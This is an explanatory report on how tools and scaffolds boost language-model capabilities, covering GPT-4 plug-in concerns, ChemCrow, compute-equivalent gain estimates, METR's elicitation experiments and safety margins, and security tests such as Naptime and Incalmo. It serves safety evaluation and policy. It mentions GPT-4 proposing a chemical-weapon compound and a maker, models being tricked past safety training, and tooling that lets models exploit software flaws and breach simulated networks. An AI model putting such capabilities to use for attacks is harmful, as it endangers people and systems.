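Three weeks after the launch, the *Financial Times* published interviews with more than a dozen people who had tested GPT-4. Many thought that OpenAI had carried out a rigorous safety assessment. But Murgia reports that they shared a concern about connecting language models to outside sources of knowledge through plug-ins.

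José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher at the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said the GPT-4 he had tested was "frozen" because it could not learn or remember anything new. He said it could become a very powerful system if it had access to the internet. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, had given GPT-4 access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. He said it had suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found somewhere to make it. OpenAI used such findings to change the model before release. White expected tools like these to benefit chemists, but he also saw a significant risk that people would use them for dangerous chemistry.

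Heather Frase of Georgetown University argued more generally that systems behave differently once people use them in real conditions, so testing had to continue after release. She also proposed a public record of incidents. OpenAI replied that it took safety seriously, had tested the plug-ins before launch and would update GPT-4 regularly as more people used it. This answers the charge of carelessness but only partly answers Frase, because OpenAI could update the model without finding out what new tools let it do.

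The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, made a broader case against plug-ins. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, who had tested GPT-4, told the *Financial Times* that plug-ins risked leaving humans "out of the loop". The organisation's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* argued that a person had previously needed to carry out whatever a language model suggested, whereas a model with plug-ins could act on its own. People already knew how to trick GPT-4 into ignoring its safety training, so a tricked model might now do harmful things as well as describe them. OpenAI's confirmation step was a partial defence, but it offered little protection when the user had bad intentions.

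The newsletter also warned that developers could connect the same plug-ins to models with weaker safeguards. The format made this quite likely, since a plug-in was an ordinary web service with a description in plain English, and neither depended on GPT-4. OpenAI expected open standards for such connections to emerge. It later retired ChatGPT plug-ins, but an open standard did emerge, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

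The third argument was about competition. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, which gave the model access to more than 5,000 applications. The Center for AI Safety thought OpenAI's decision had likely put pressure on Anthropic. The timing fits, although Anthropic may well have started the work before the announcement.

Supporters of plug-ins had good arguments too. A model that can look things up makes fewer errors about recent events and can cite sources for the user to check. Withholding plug-ins also would not have kept tools away from GPT-4, because developers with access through OpenAI's API could already connect it to any tool they liked, as the chemistry tester had done. But plug-ins increased the number of people involved. Someone who couldn't write code could now give GPT-4 a new tool, and companies had a reason to make tools for it.

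Some of the worries about third-party plug-ins proved justified. Iqbal later reported in *Applying a Systematic Evaluation to OpenAIs ChatGPT Plugins* that some plug-ins in OpenAI's ecosystem showed the potential for security, privacy and safety problems.

### ChemCrow: a similar set of tools within weeks

On 11 April 2023, four weeks after GPT-4's release, researchers in Switzerland and at the University of Rochester published *ChemCrow* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), which describes a chemistry agent that worked much like the one in OpenAI's experiment. They gave GPT-4 a set of 13 tools, including web search, literature search, a planner for chemical reactions and a program for finding the price of a molecule. They connected the tools through LangChain, a free software library, instead of ChatGPT's plug-ins, and used ReAct's cycle of thoughts, actions and results.

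White, a member of the team, had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, so a group without early access might have needed more than four weeks to do the work. But other developers could also use the model, much of the software was open source, and the team said that adding a tool required only a description in ordinary language.

The researchers compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 12 tasks and scored the answers from 1 to 10. ChemCrow averaged 9.25 for chemical accuracy, against 4.79 for GPT-4. For task completion, the scores were 9.62 and 6.87. GPT-4 typically named the wrong molecule or predicted the wrong reaction, and tools are good at preventing both errors.

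These scores probably exaggerate the benefit. Bran and colleagues helped choose the tasks, graded the answers themselves and used only one answer from each system per task. They acknowledged possible bias and recommended that independent chemists compare the systems. ChemCrow also made basic mistakes. When asked whether it was cheaper to make a cholesterol drug or buy it, it compared the price of whole packages of ingredients with the price of one milligram of the drug, and recommended buying.

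The team also asked GPT-4 to grade the answers, and it rated the two systems about equally. It apparently couldn't recognise errors in chemistry it didn't understand. Human graders thought the tools had greatly improved the answers, so GPT-4's failure to detect the improvement is a problem for anyone who uses a language model to grade safety tests.

A year later, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) reported a stronger evaluation of ChemCrow, which by then had 18 tools. Four expert chemists compared its answers with those of GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks. They strongly preferred ChemCrow overall, particularly on the harder tasks. GPT-4 did better on some easy tasks, probably because it had memorised the answers from its training data. The experts rated both systems' reasoning about equally, as expected, since both rely on the same model.

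The later version could also operate an IBM robotic laboratory. It planned and produced an insect repellent and three known catalysts. When the laboratory's software rejected instructions, ChemCrow revised them until they were valid. ChemCrow automated the work of connecting the tools, though Bran and colleagues observed that a person with access to the same tools could probably have got the same results by using them one at a time.

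In 2023, the team warned that GPT-4's safeguards became fragile once it was part of a system like ChemCrow, and that people could misuse such systems. The 2024 version checked for controlled chemicals and stopped if it found one. The researchers considered more extensive measures unnecessary at that point because the risks were similar to those of using the open-source tools separately, but said this could change if someone added a riskier tool. That is reasonable for a fixed set of 18 tools, but someone has to reassess it whenever the set grows.

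*ChemToolAgent* (2024) later tested a newer agent on a wider range of problems and found that the effect of tools depended heavily on the task. On general chemistry questions, the agent did worse than the same kind of model without tools, mainly because it made small mistakes midway through its reasoning, such as overlooking information. The researchers suggested that handling the tools made it harder for the model to reason. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2026 review, lists complicated installation and unreliable tool calls among the obstacles to using ChemCrow for complex work on catalysts.

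## Late 2023 and 2024: the first estimates of what tests leave out

By late 2023, researchers had published many results for models with tools, but each came from a different test with its own scale. A 25-point rise on school word problems was hard to compare with higher marks from a chemist. Two groups then tried to estimate the gains more generally. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues converted published results into a common unit and found that tools could improve performance more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would. In March 2024, METR, the evaluation group that began as ARC's team, reported an experiment in which extra tools raised GPT-4's score by 8 percentage points, though the increase could have been due to chance.

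### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues studied post-training enhancements, which are improvements made to a model after its main training. These include tools, better prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. They compared the enhancements in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute generally do better on a wide range of tests, so compute can serve as a rough scale of ability.

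The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
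4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much on that test as training with five times the compute. The definition assumes that developers trained every model with the most efficient balance between its size and the amount of data. If they wasted much of the compute used to train a large model, a small model with a tool would look better than it should.

Toolformer, the model that learned to call a calculator and other simple tools, shows how this works. Its starting point, GPT-J, took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train and scored 7.5% on the ASDiv word problems. With tools, it scored 40.4%. Nobody knows how much compute a model without tools would have needed to reach 40.4%. But GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations and scored only 14.0%, so the answer is probably more than that:

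C′ / C > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.7

Davidson and colleagues round this to "more than 20". Most of their estimates are lower bounds of this type. They looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger ordinary one and took the ratio of the two models' training compute. If several pairs on the same test qualified, they usually kept the one with the highest ratio.

ASDiv also shows how a bound can attribute a gain to the wrong cause. With its tool calls blocked, Toolformer still scored 14.8%, slightly more than GPT-3. By the same reasoning, the fine-tuning alone was equivalent to more than 20 times the compute on this test. Schick and colleagues suspected that training on many worked calculations had improved the model's own arithmetic. The other two sets of word problems are better evidence for the calculator, because Toolformer beat GPT-3 on them only when it could use its tools.

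### Gains and costs of the early tools

Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains for three systems that give a model outside information or computation. They expressed the compute used for the extra training as a share of the original training compute.

| System | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, word problems and dates | More than 20 | About 0.1% |
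| Toolformer | Open questions | More than 7 | About 0.1% |
| Toolformer | Questions in other languages | About 1 (no gain) | About 0.1% |
| WebGPT, with eight times the demonstrations | Question answering | About 13 | About 0.01% |
| WebGPT, choosing the best of several answers | TruthfulQA | More than 220 | About 0.02% |
| Text retrieval | Wikitext103 | 43 | Under 3.3% |
| Text retrieval | C4 | 8 and 17 | Under 3.3% |
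| Text retrieval | Curation Corpus and LAMBADA | Almost none | Under 3.3% |

The figure of 13 for WebGPT compares a larger set of browsing demonstrations with a smaller one, so it reflects practice with the browser more than access to it. The 220 comes from a 760-million-parameter model, which improved more with WebGPT's methods than it would have by growing to 175 billion parameters. Part of that gain came from choosing among several answers rather than from the browser.

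The retrieval system, RETRO, looks up passages similar to the text the model is predicting. Its gain ranged from almost nothing to 43, depending on the text. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, point out that the 43 came from a test whose text closely resembled passages in the training data. A lookup system will do well when its database contains something close to the answer.

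Across the enhancements in the survey, the gain was typically between 5 and 30 on relevant tests. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Some methods also made the model up to about 100 times more expensive to run, but one user can often afford that for a single important task. The estimates leave out labour, which can be considerable. One method for checking mathematical reasoning needed 800,000 human judgements.

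These cost figures are now out of date. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts the main training run at 90–99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but notes that later stages can now use a significant amount too. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that GPT-5 probably used less because OpenAI put more effort into post-training on a smaller model. Training compute is therefore a weaker guide to a model's ability than it was, which weakens the unit as well as the cost estimates. But adding a tool can still cost very little, because a written description is often enough.

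### Reasons to distrust the largest figures

Davidson and colleagues relied on the papers that introduced each method and ran no experiments themselves. Those papers tend to feature the tests on which the method does best. Researchers are also more likely to include a comparison with a much larger model when their own model does better. Davidson and colleagues therefore had little confidence in any single estimate, but they thought the estimates were informative as a group.

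A very high gain can also mean that extra compute doesn't help with the task. On DATESET, a set of questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago, Toolformer scored 27.3% with its calendar. GPT-J scored 3.9%, GPT-3 scored 0.8%, and a model of intermediate size scored 1.3%. No amount of training can give a model today's date, so C′ may not exist. Tasks that require action, such as running a program on a server, raise the same problem, because a model without tools can't do them.

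The estimates for agents are especially weak. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold that explores many sequences of actions and uses feedback to choose among them. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute, but LATS also made GPT-3.5 about 80 times more expensive to run.

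On the HotpotQA questions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 400. GPT-4 had scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 without a scaffold, so they assumed that every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. LATS scored 71 and the simpler ReAct method scored 32, a difference of 39 points, which gives

10^(39/15) ≈ 400

The assumed relationship between compute and score rests on two data points, which are too few to show whether a straight line is the right fit. If the gap between the models had been 20 points instead of 15, the same formula would have given an estimate of about 90. OpenAI had not published the training compute of either model, so the factor of ten was also a guess. Davidson and colleagues called the result very uncertain. They also applied the same type of calculation to Minerva, a model that was fine-tuned on scientific papers and took the most common of many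 answers. This gave an estimate of 1,200,000 for a set of mathematics problems. They considered some of their Minerva estimates implausibly high.

They also checked one of their own estimates against newer data. In the original experiments with PaLM, asking for step-by-step reasoning improved results on several tests as much as using more than 9 times the compute. With models from a 2023 study, which had probably made better use of their training compute, the gain was equivalent to only 1.2 to 2 times the compute on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the estimate was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The newer tests also involved less mathematics, which lowered the gain. Even so, the size of the drop is a good reason to treat the other figures from that period with caution.

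### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR measured gains directly by holding either the model or the scaffold fixed and changing the other. Its test had 195 tasks in 12 families. In some, the agent had to repair a server, build a simple web service or copy the workings of a small online game. Others were hard science questions, research questions that required browsing, or rough numerical estimates. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the total score, coding and computer work about 36%, and cybersecurity and AI research the remaining 3%.

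The team tested several versions of GPT-4, from the base model, which had only learned to continue text, to OpenAI's update of June 2023. It built four scaffolds, which roughly followed its own progress over the previous year:

- The basic scaffold had a short prompt and two tools, a command line and a Python interpreter.
- The chat scaffold used OpenAI's own format for conversations and tool calls.
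- The third scaffold added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and organising the model's reasoning.
- The most advanced scaffold generated eight possible actions at each step. A reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the most promising one.

Every agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need. Performance had levelled off by that limit, so a higher one would probably not have helped these agents much.

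With the basic scaffold, the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, and the June 2023 version completed 30%, with a margin of 6 points. METR puts the increase at 26 points before rounding, about as much as its most advanced agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. Both versions of GPT-4 had the same two tools, but OpenAI's training had made the model much better at using them.

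METR's own improvements then raised the June version's score from 30% to 38%, again with a margin of 6 points. This increase was not statistically significant. A rough calculation that treats the two scores as independent puts the gain between slightly below zero and about 16 points, so the extra tools and the reward model may have done nothing or may have helped substantially.

The team also tried two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. The ReAct version had performed very poorly until the team borrowed code from the basic scaffold to handle long outputs and commands that never finished.

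METR listed reasons why its estimates might be too high or too low. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so more work could have raised the 5%. It had included some task families only after seeing an agent succeed at some of their tasks, which could exaggerate the differences between agents. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service and left out many obvious techniques. Its tasks also did not focus on dangerous abilities, which OpenAI might have done less to bring out. METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

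### Why 20-fold and 8 points can both be right

The two studies used different baselines. Toolformer's 20-fold gain was measured against models that had no tools. METR's 8-point gain was measured against an agent that already had a command line and a Python interpreter; the improved agent had more tools and a better way of choosing actions. An agent that can run Python can already do arithmetic, so giving it a calculator would add very little.

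Toolformer and METR also used different kinds of tests. Toolformer's largest gains came on questions that suited one of its tools, such as arithmetic problems for the calculator. METR averaged across many kinds of tasks, which can hide a large gain on one of them. For instance, server repairs counted for 7% of its total score, so a new tool that raised success on them from zero to 100% would have added only 7 points overall, less than the gain that METR could not distinguish from chance.

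The scaffolds with the highest estimates, such as LATS, also rely on the agent submitting several answers and learning from feedback on each. METR left them out because its agents could submit only one answer. Someone who can check each attempt, for example by running a program to see if it works, may get more from such a scaffold than METR's results suggest.

METR's results convert very roughly into Davidson and colleagues' unit. If GPT-4 took ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5 and this added about 26 points, then 8 points correspond to 10^(8/26), or about twice the compute. Like the estimate of 400, this figure is weak because it relies on two models and a guess about their compute. It still suggests that METR's extra tools helped far less than Toolformer's first ones, even when measured in the same unit.

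Davidson and colleagues' survey supports the claim that a suitable first tool can greatly improve a model at a narrow task for little money. METR's experiment supports the more modest claim that a small team could not easily transform a model that its developer had already trained to act as an agent. Whether the gains have shrunk since then is a separate dispute. For safety testing, the narrow gains may matter more than the average, because one dangerous ability is enough to cause harm.

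### The safety margin

Both groups concluded that developers should introduce safeguards before a model's test scores reach the level they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues call the gap between this earlier threshold and the dangerous level a safety buffer, and METR calls it a safety margin. The model stays below the dangerous level as long as the gap is larger than the amount by which other people can later raise its score. That amount includes any overhang the testers missed and the effect of tools people invent later.

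The argument depends on enhancements being cheap. Few organisations could spend $50 million to train a model like GPT-4, but many could spend $5,000 to improve one. Rules that apply only to large training runs would therefore miss many of the people who can make a model more capable. Davidson and colleagues thought a developer might need a smaller margin if it runs the model on its own computers, because it can monitor how customers use the model and stop dangerous uses. The developer can no longer do this for every copy once it publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them.

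The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that had certain dangerous abilities or could gain them through post-training techniques costing less than 1% of its total training cost (Anthropic, 2023). These techniques included tools and scaffolds. In its tests for such abilities, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered the threshold for stronger safeguards met once the model passed half of the tasks.

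A 1% limit covers Toolformer and WebGPT, but it could miss improvements that take more compute. Minerva's fine-tuning used about 10% as much compute as the original training, and it improved performance on hard mathematics problems as much as a more than 67-fold increase in training compute would have. The limit also applied to the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, so the buffer had to cover any discovered later. If a released model proved more capable than the tests had shown, the company planned to stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks. According to a passage of the old policy quoted in the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the buffer was supposed to make withdrawing the model unnecessary in most cases.

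### Choosing the size of the margin

A small margin could let a dangerous model through, while a very large one would require burdensome safeguards for harmless models. To choose a sensible margin, a developer needs to estimate how much other people could improve the model before the next test.

METR (2024) published an example of how to do this for agents. The method sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes at level 0 to between 64 and 256 hours at level 6. The agent's average success rate at each level is added up to give a total, L, which converts into a time horizon in hours:

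H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent completes every task at level 0, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four levels, and none beyond that. These rates add up to about 3.3, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. If a new tool raised the agent's success from 50% to 100% at level 3 and from 10% to 60% at level 4, the total would rise by 1 and the horizon would quadruple to nearly 7 hours. A developer that expected such a tool would have to plan for an agent with the longer horizon.

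METR recommended adjusting the measured score for future elicitation and larger training runs before comparing it with any threshold, but it did not feel able to defend a general rule for the size of the adjustment. Instead, it offered what it called a very conservative bound. If an agent's horizon was below one hour, METR thought that releasing the model, or training a successor with up to four times the compute, was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from autonomous AI.

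Good testing can reduce how much the margin has to cover. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) tells evaluators to separate spurious failures from real ones. A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly any task, such as correcting a scaffold that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators should fix these failures or count the attempts as successes, but keep real failures, which have no obvious fix, in the score. Real failures can include those caused by the lack of a tool that would take a lot of work to build. If someone later builds and publishes such a tool, others can fix the failure without repeating that work, so the margin has to allow for this.

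Evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and believe the margin is large enough. METR suggested checking these declarations later, either by having another team try to improve the model or by comparing the forecast with how well agents eventually perform. This would make it easier to hold developers to account for their estimates, though a check after release may come too late to prevent harm. METR had not yet run a full evaluation with these guidelines and described them as reasoned guesses.

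If a developer's team can't greatly improve a model in a month, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will without a large effort. The team might still have overlooked a simple trick, and general progress on agents could make the same improvement easy a year later. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* makes a similar point about models whose parameters are public. A team of testers can stand in for a particular attacker but not for the whole machine learning research community, so the developer has to forecast improvements and watch for them.

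Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses asking testers to put in more effort than any attacker would, but describes this as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. It leaves the right amount open. Developers have published little about how they choose their margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% for its account of how it allows for post-training enhancements, partly because it did not explain which enhancements it used or how it forecast new ones.

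### An attempt to forecast the gains

Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to make such a forecast for SaferAI, an organisation that works on quantitative risk assessments of AI models. They extended Davidson and colleagues' data to estimate the trend in how quickly enhancements improve a fixed model.

They first reduced each gain to a value for an imaginary average task. For example, they took WebGPT's gain on question answering as 20 and judged that it helped with about two-fifths of the kinds of task that mattered, which made it 8. They then estimated how well the enhancements worked together. Because Toolformer overlaps with WebGPT and retrieval, they raised its gain of 7 to the power of 0.3 before multiplying it by the 9 they had assigned to those two combined, which gave 16 for all three.

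To combine the five categories of enhancement, they sorted the categories' gains from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and used the formula

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

The total counts only the best category when the constant M is 0, and every category's full benefit when M is 1. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 by judgement, which made the total grow about tenfold a year. It grew about fourfold a year with M at 0.3 and about 40-fold with M at 0.8. A developer planning a year ahead would therefore need a compute margin ten times larger if M were 0.8 than if it were 0.3.

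The estimated total is even more sensitive to M. The latest gains for the five categories were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. With these, the formula gives a total of about 1,200 when M is 0.3, 45,000 when it is 0.6, and 2.4 million when it is 0.8. Very little published research had measured how the enhancements combine, so there was too little data to determine which value was best.

METR's four scaffolds represent about a year of work, so they allow only a limited comparison with these forecasts. By the rough conversion above, their gain was equivalent to about doubling the compute, well below even the slowest forecast. However, the forecasts also included fine-tuning, and OpenAI's post-training accounted for most of the improvement METR saw. A single growth rate therefore doesn't reliably predict how much outsiders can improve a model that its developer has already trained well.

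Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. They expected the gains for any fixed model to slow eventually, arguing that no enhancement could realistically make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They concluded that compute-equivalent gain has "serious flaws", especially over long periods, and recommended that future work mostly track performance itself. They mainly proposed experiments that add different combinations of enhancements to the same model and measure the results, including on tests of dangerous abilities.

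## 2024 to early 2026: security tests whose results changed when models got tools

An average like METR's could hide a large gain in computer security. In 2023, OpenAI found GPT-4 poor at exploiting software flaws. Two later experiments gave models the same security problems with and without specialised tools. In both, models that failed almost every problem without the tools solved many with them, though a mistake in the test accounted for part of one reported gain.

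### Meta's tests of software exploitation

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could exploit software flaws, which means finding an input that makes a program do something its author did not intend. The Meta team used programs of about 100 lines, each with a flaw built in. They generated most of the programs at random so that models couldn't have memorised the answers, and they made sure that the random ones could be solved.

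Some problems involved a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. A model earned half a point for changing a neighbouring value and a full point for changing it to the required value. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05, and most other models scored zero. On a group of database problems, GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% and most models again scored zero.

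Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". They added that models with better general coding skills did better on the tests, so scores might rise as those skills improved.

The model received the whole program and had to reply with only the input, without writing out its reasoning. It couldn't run the program or use Python for calculations. Yet the same paper points out that developers attach code interpreters to language models because the models are fairly weak at mathematical reasoning. The paper also tests whether a model will agree to misuse an interpreter, but its exploitation tests did not provide one.

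### The same problems with a debugger

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought Meta's format made the problems unrealistically hard. A human researcher guesses at a flaw, tests the guess and revises it, often many times. Glazunov and Brand argued that a test allowing only one answer, with no chance to try it out first, could miss a breakthrough in what models can do.

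They reran two groups of Meta's problems with Project Naptime, a scaffold they had been developing since mid-2023 and had named for the naps it might one day let them take. It gave the model four tools:

- A code browser displayed any part of the program and found where other parts referred to it.
- A Python tool handled calculations and prepared precise inputs.
- A debugger ran the program and let the model pause it to inspect values in memory.
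- A reporting tool let the model submit a solution or give up.

The scaffold then checked each submission automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a plausible explanation was correct. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps.

These are the average scores on the buffer-overflow problems. "Plain" means Meta's original prompt without tools. When a model had several attempts at a problem, only the best one counted.

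| Model | 1 attempt, plain | 1 attempt, tools | 10 attempts, plain | 10 attempts, tools | 20 attempts, plain | 20 attempts, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

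GPT-4 Turbo's score for one plain attempt was close to the 0.05 that Meta had reported. With tools and ten attempts, it got a perfect score. Two things changed between those results, and the table makes it possible to separate them. The total rise was 0.98, and the part that belongs to the tools depends on which change comes first:

- If the tools come first, they raise the score by 0.69, from 0.02 to 0.71, and the extra attempts add 0.29.
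- If the extra attempts come first, they raise the score by 0.10, from 0.02 to 0.12, and the tools add 0.88.

So the tools account for between 70% and 90% of the rise. Every success in the plain runs was partial and worth half a point, so Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off at around 0.50, and more attempts would not have closed the gap.

A model with tools could try several inputs within the 16 steps of a single run, so the 20 plain attempts, which also allow many guesses, are a useful comparison. They scored 0.20, against 0.71 for a single run with tools, so GPT-4 Turbo benefited mainly from being able to calculate and to see the result of each try. But Naptime also let it write out its reasoning, which Meta's prompt had forbidden. Glazunov and Brand did not report the effect of that change separately, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the debugger and the other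 tools.

### Why GPT-3.5 Turbo barely gained

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with 20 attempts without tools and 0.21 with 20 attempts with them. To succeed with Naptime, a model had to request the source code, write valid Python, run the program and report the result. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models had trouble doing all of this reliably in one run. The smallest model in the multiplication tests had a similar problem with its calculator.

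The wording of the task also contributed to the low scores. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's initial prompt mentioned that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with tools and 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly. Its score of 0.21 is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't use the tools, and a tester who used only the original prompt would have underestimated both models.

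### A mistake in the second test

In the other group of problems, which Meta called advanced memory corruption, the model had to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.76 with Naptime's tools and 20 attempts.

Much of that increase came from software that Glazunov and Brand had added to detect memory errors, not from the model's tools. They added it because a program with corrupted memory doesn't always crash in a consistent way. This change alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score for one plain attempt, from 0.16 to 0.32.

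They then noticed that some of the programs had an easy solution Meta had not intended. A check in the code made the program crash when it met an unexpected character, so a model could succeed without finding the real flaw. After they removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, slightly below Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.58.

On the corrected problems, tools helped much less in a single attempt than they had with buffer overflows. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.26 to 0.32 with tools, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 0.27 to 0.22 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.22 to 0.19. The benefit appeared mainly over 20 attempts, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 without tools and 0.55 with them. Longer runs might have raised the scores further, since doubling the limit to 32 steps had raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.76 before the correction.

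Glazunov and Brand warned against reading any of these scores as real-world skill. Meta's problems always contained a flaw that the model could reach by typing an input. In a large piece of software, much of the work is deciding where to look and understanding what an attacker could control. They thought models still had to improve substantially before making much difference to a security researcher's daily work. This practical judgement was close to Meta's, which may well have been right about the models of 2024, although a score of 0.05 was poor evidence for it.

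### Incalmo: attacks on whole networks

Naptime worked on one small program at a time, but real intruders usually have to move through several computers. For *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (2025), Singer, Jain and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers to test whether language models could do this. They modelled one network on Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a major data breach in 2017, and another on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. On the pipeline network the goal was to reach the computers that controlled physical equipment, and on the other nine it was to copy all the critical data.

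The researchers first tested three models with ordinary tools. The models had a command line on Kali Linux, a widely available version of Linux for security testing, with all the software the attacks required. Each model had five trials on each network. The only success in all those trials came when Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied one of the 25 files on a network. The researchers also tried PentestGPT, which suggests steps for a person to carry out, and it achieved none of the goals.

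To find out why, Singer and colleagues mapped the stages an attacker could reach on each network, from discovering a computer to copying its files. The Equifax network had 246 stages. With ordinary tools, the models reached at most 30% of the stages on any network. Many of their commands could not have advanced the attack, for example because they targeted a flaw that wasn't there. Other commands were sensible, but the models wrote them incorrectly.

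The team then built Incalmo, software that sits between the model and the network. The model chooses a high-level task, such as scanning a network or moving from one computer to another, and Incalmo generates and runs the detailed commands that the model would otherwise have to write. Incalmo also records what the model has discovered and can list possible routes to the goal. Instructions in the prompt explain how to use Incalmo, so the model needs no retraining.

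With Incalmo, at least one model fully succeeded on five of the ten networks and at least partly succeeded on nine. With ordinary tools, no model fully succeeded on any network, and models partly succeeded on only one. On the Equifax network, all six models tested with Incalmo copied some of the data, and four copied all of it. These figures come from the second version of the paper. A later revision presents a collection of test networks called MHBench and describes Incalmo as using specialised task agents.

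The figures count the best of five trials, each lasting up to 75 minutes, because a real attacker could also try again. Models generally did not achieve full success reliably. The most consistent were Claude Haiku 3.5, which succeeded in all five trials on the pipeline network, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which succeeded in four of five on the Equifax network. Partial successes often happened because a model stopped after achieving one goal, even though it could have got information about other routes from Incalmo.

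### How much of the success belonged to the model

Singer and colleagues removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered. When they replaced the high-level tasks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, no model achieved any part of a goal on any network. When they kept the high-level tasks but stopped the models from consulting the record and the list of routes, they still succeeded on some networks, but fewer than before. The main benefit therefore came from software that could translate a correctly chosen task into the right series of commands.

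Using Incalmo mattered more than the size of the model. On the network where Sonnet 3.5 had copied one file using ordinary tools, the smaller Haiku 3.5 copied all 25 with Incalmo. Across the ten networks, smaller models with Incalmo fully succeeded on five, while larger models without it fully succeeded on none.

The models could already choose a sensible next target, but they could show this only once the Incalmo toolkit handled the commands for them. The ability to break into a computer came from Incalmo itself, which contained five exploits and matched them to known flaws.

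Anthropic cautioned in its summary of the study that the researchers had built some of the tooling with these scenarios in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new tools. An attacker who knew less about the target would have started with less suitable tools. The simulated networks also had no active defences, and every attack relied on publicly known flaws.

Even so, testers should count Incalmo as feasible support. A small group of researchers built it on an existing open-source program, designed it so that others could add tasks and exploits, and planned to publish the code.

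### A later model with ordinary tools

By January 2026, Anthropic had tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on many of these networks. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's report that the model could now succeed on "a minority of the networks" without the custom toolkit. On the Equifax network, it copied all the simulated personal data using only a command line on Kali Linux.

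Anthropic reports on a companion page that the model succeeded on that network in two of five trials, and that without the toolkit it couldn't make meaningful progress on five of the nine networks tested.

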